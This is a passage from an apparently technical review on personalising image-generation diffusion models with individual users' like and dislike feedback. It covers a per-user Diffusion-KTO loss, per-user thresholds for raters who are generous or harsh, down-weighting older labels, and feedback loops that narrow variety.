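Two other methods condition on the user. *Premier* (2026) learns an embedding for each training user from the images in that person's preference history and represents a new user as a weighted combination of existing embeddings. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) uses feedback closer to individual likes and dislikes, namely each user's ratings of single images. It trains a diffusion model with the usual denoising loss, conditioned on the user and the rating that user gave each image. This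 resembles the conditional SFT baseline that adds "good image" or "bad image" to the prompt.

None of these studies trains an image generator with a KTO-type loss on real people's individual verdicts. The change to the loss would be small. Following Dang and colleagues, the drop in denoising error for user $u$ would become

$$r_t(x_0,u)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c,u)\|^2$$

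and the rest of Diffusion-KTO could stay as it is. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that Diffusion-KTO can fit a model to one user comes only from the two simulated users.

### Generous and harsh users

A "like" on a single image carries little information if the user likes almost everything. If a user likes 190 of 200 images, the labels contain at most 57 bits of information, compared with 200 bits for an even split. Choices between pairs avoid this problem because the user picks one of the two images, however easily pleased they are.

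Diffusion-KTO's fixed sampling rate works badly for users who like or dislike almost every image. With 190 likes and 10 dislikes, the published settings would show the model each disliked image 1,600 times. With 10 likes and 190 dislikes, they would show it each liked image 6,400 times. If a user dislikes everything, the model has no liked images to imitate, so training could only make it worse at denoising.

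The reference point doesn't correct for this either, because the program calculates it from the two models' denoising errors and not from how strict the user is. One solution is to give each person a separate threshold, $\tau_u$. In a model like PAT's, the probability of a like would be

$$P(u\text{ likes }x)=\sigma\big(\lambda_u^\top s(c,x)-\tau_u\big)$$

More generous users have lower thresholds. For someone who has liked all 200 images, the best-fitting threshold is minus infinity, so the estimate needs a penalty that keeps it near the population average, as PAT's penalty does for the weights. The estimated threshold could then be used to adjust the labels or the reference point before KTO training.

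Yoon and colleagues' experiments suggest another way to handle users who like most images. When acceptable images far outnumbered unwanted ones, they trained five classifiers, each on all the unwanted images and an equally large random sample of the acceptable ones. They then multiplied the five outputs, so an image scored high only if every classifier scored it high. In the Stable Diffusion test, this left unwanted text in 3.86 per cent of images, compared with 7.95 per cent for one classifier trained on all the labels.

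FABRIC's tests keep the numbers of likes and dislikes equal by marking the best image in every round as liked and the worst as disliked. But this requires comparing images, which single verdicts were supposed to make unnecessary, and when all four images in a round are good, one of them is still marked as disliked.

### Changing taste

Taste also changes, so old labels may stop being useful. A simple approach is to reduce their weight over time. If the weight halves every 30 days, a label from 90 days ago counts an eighth as much as a new one. A user who gives five labels a day would then have the equivalent of at most about 220 new labels, however long the history.

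A shorter half-life lets the system adapt faster but leaves it with less data. User embeddings and PAT's weights make this tradeoff easier to manage because the system can recalculate them from recent feedback without retraining the generator. A personal adapter would need new training, preferably from the shared model each time, because continuing from the previous adapter would carry over the old preferences.

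A personalised system also influences the feedback it receives. If it shows only pictures similar to those the user already liked, the user has no chance to like anything else. FABRIC's collapse in variety shows how quickly this could happen. Generating one image in four with the shared model would give the user something different to react to. None of the experiments above follows the same person over time, so they don't show how often to update a personal model or how much variety it needs.
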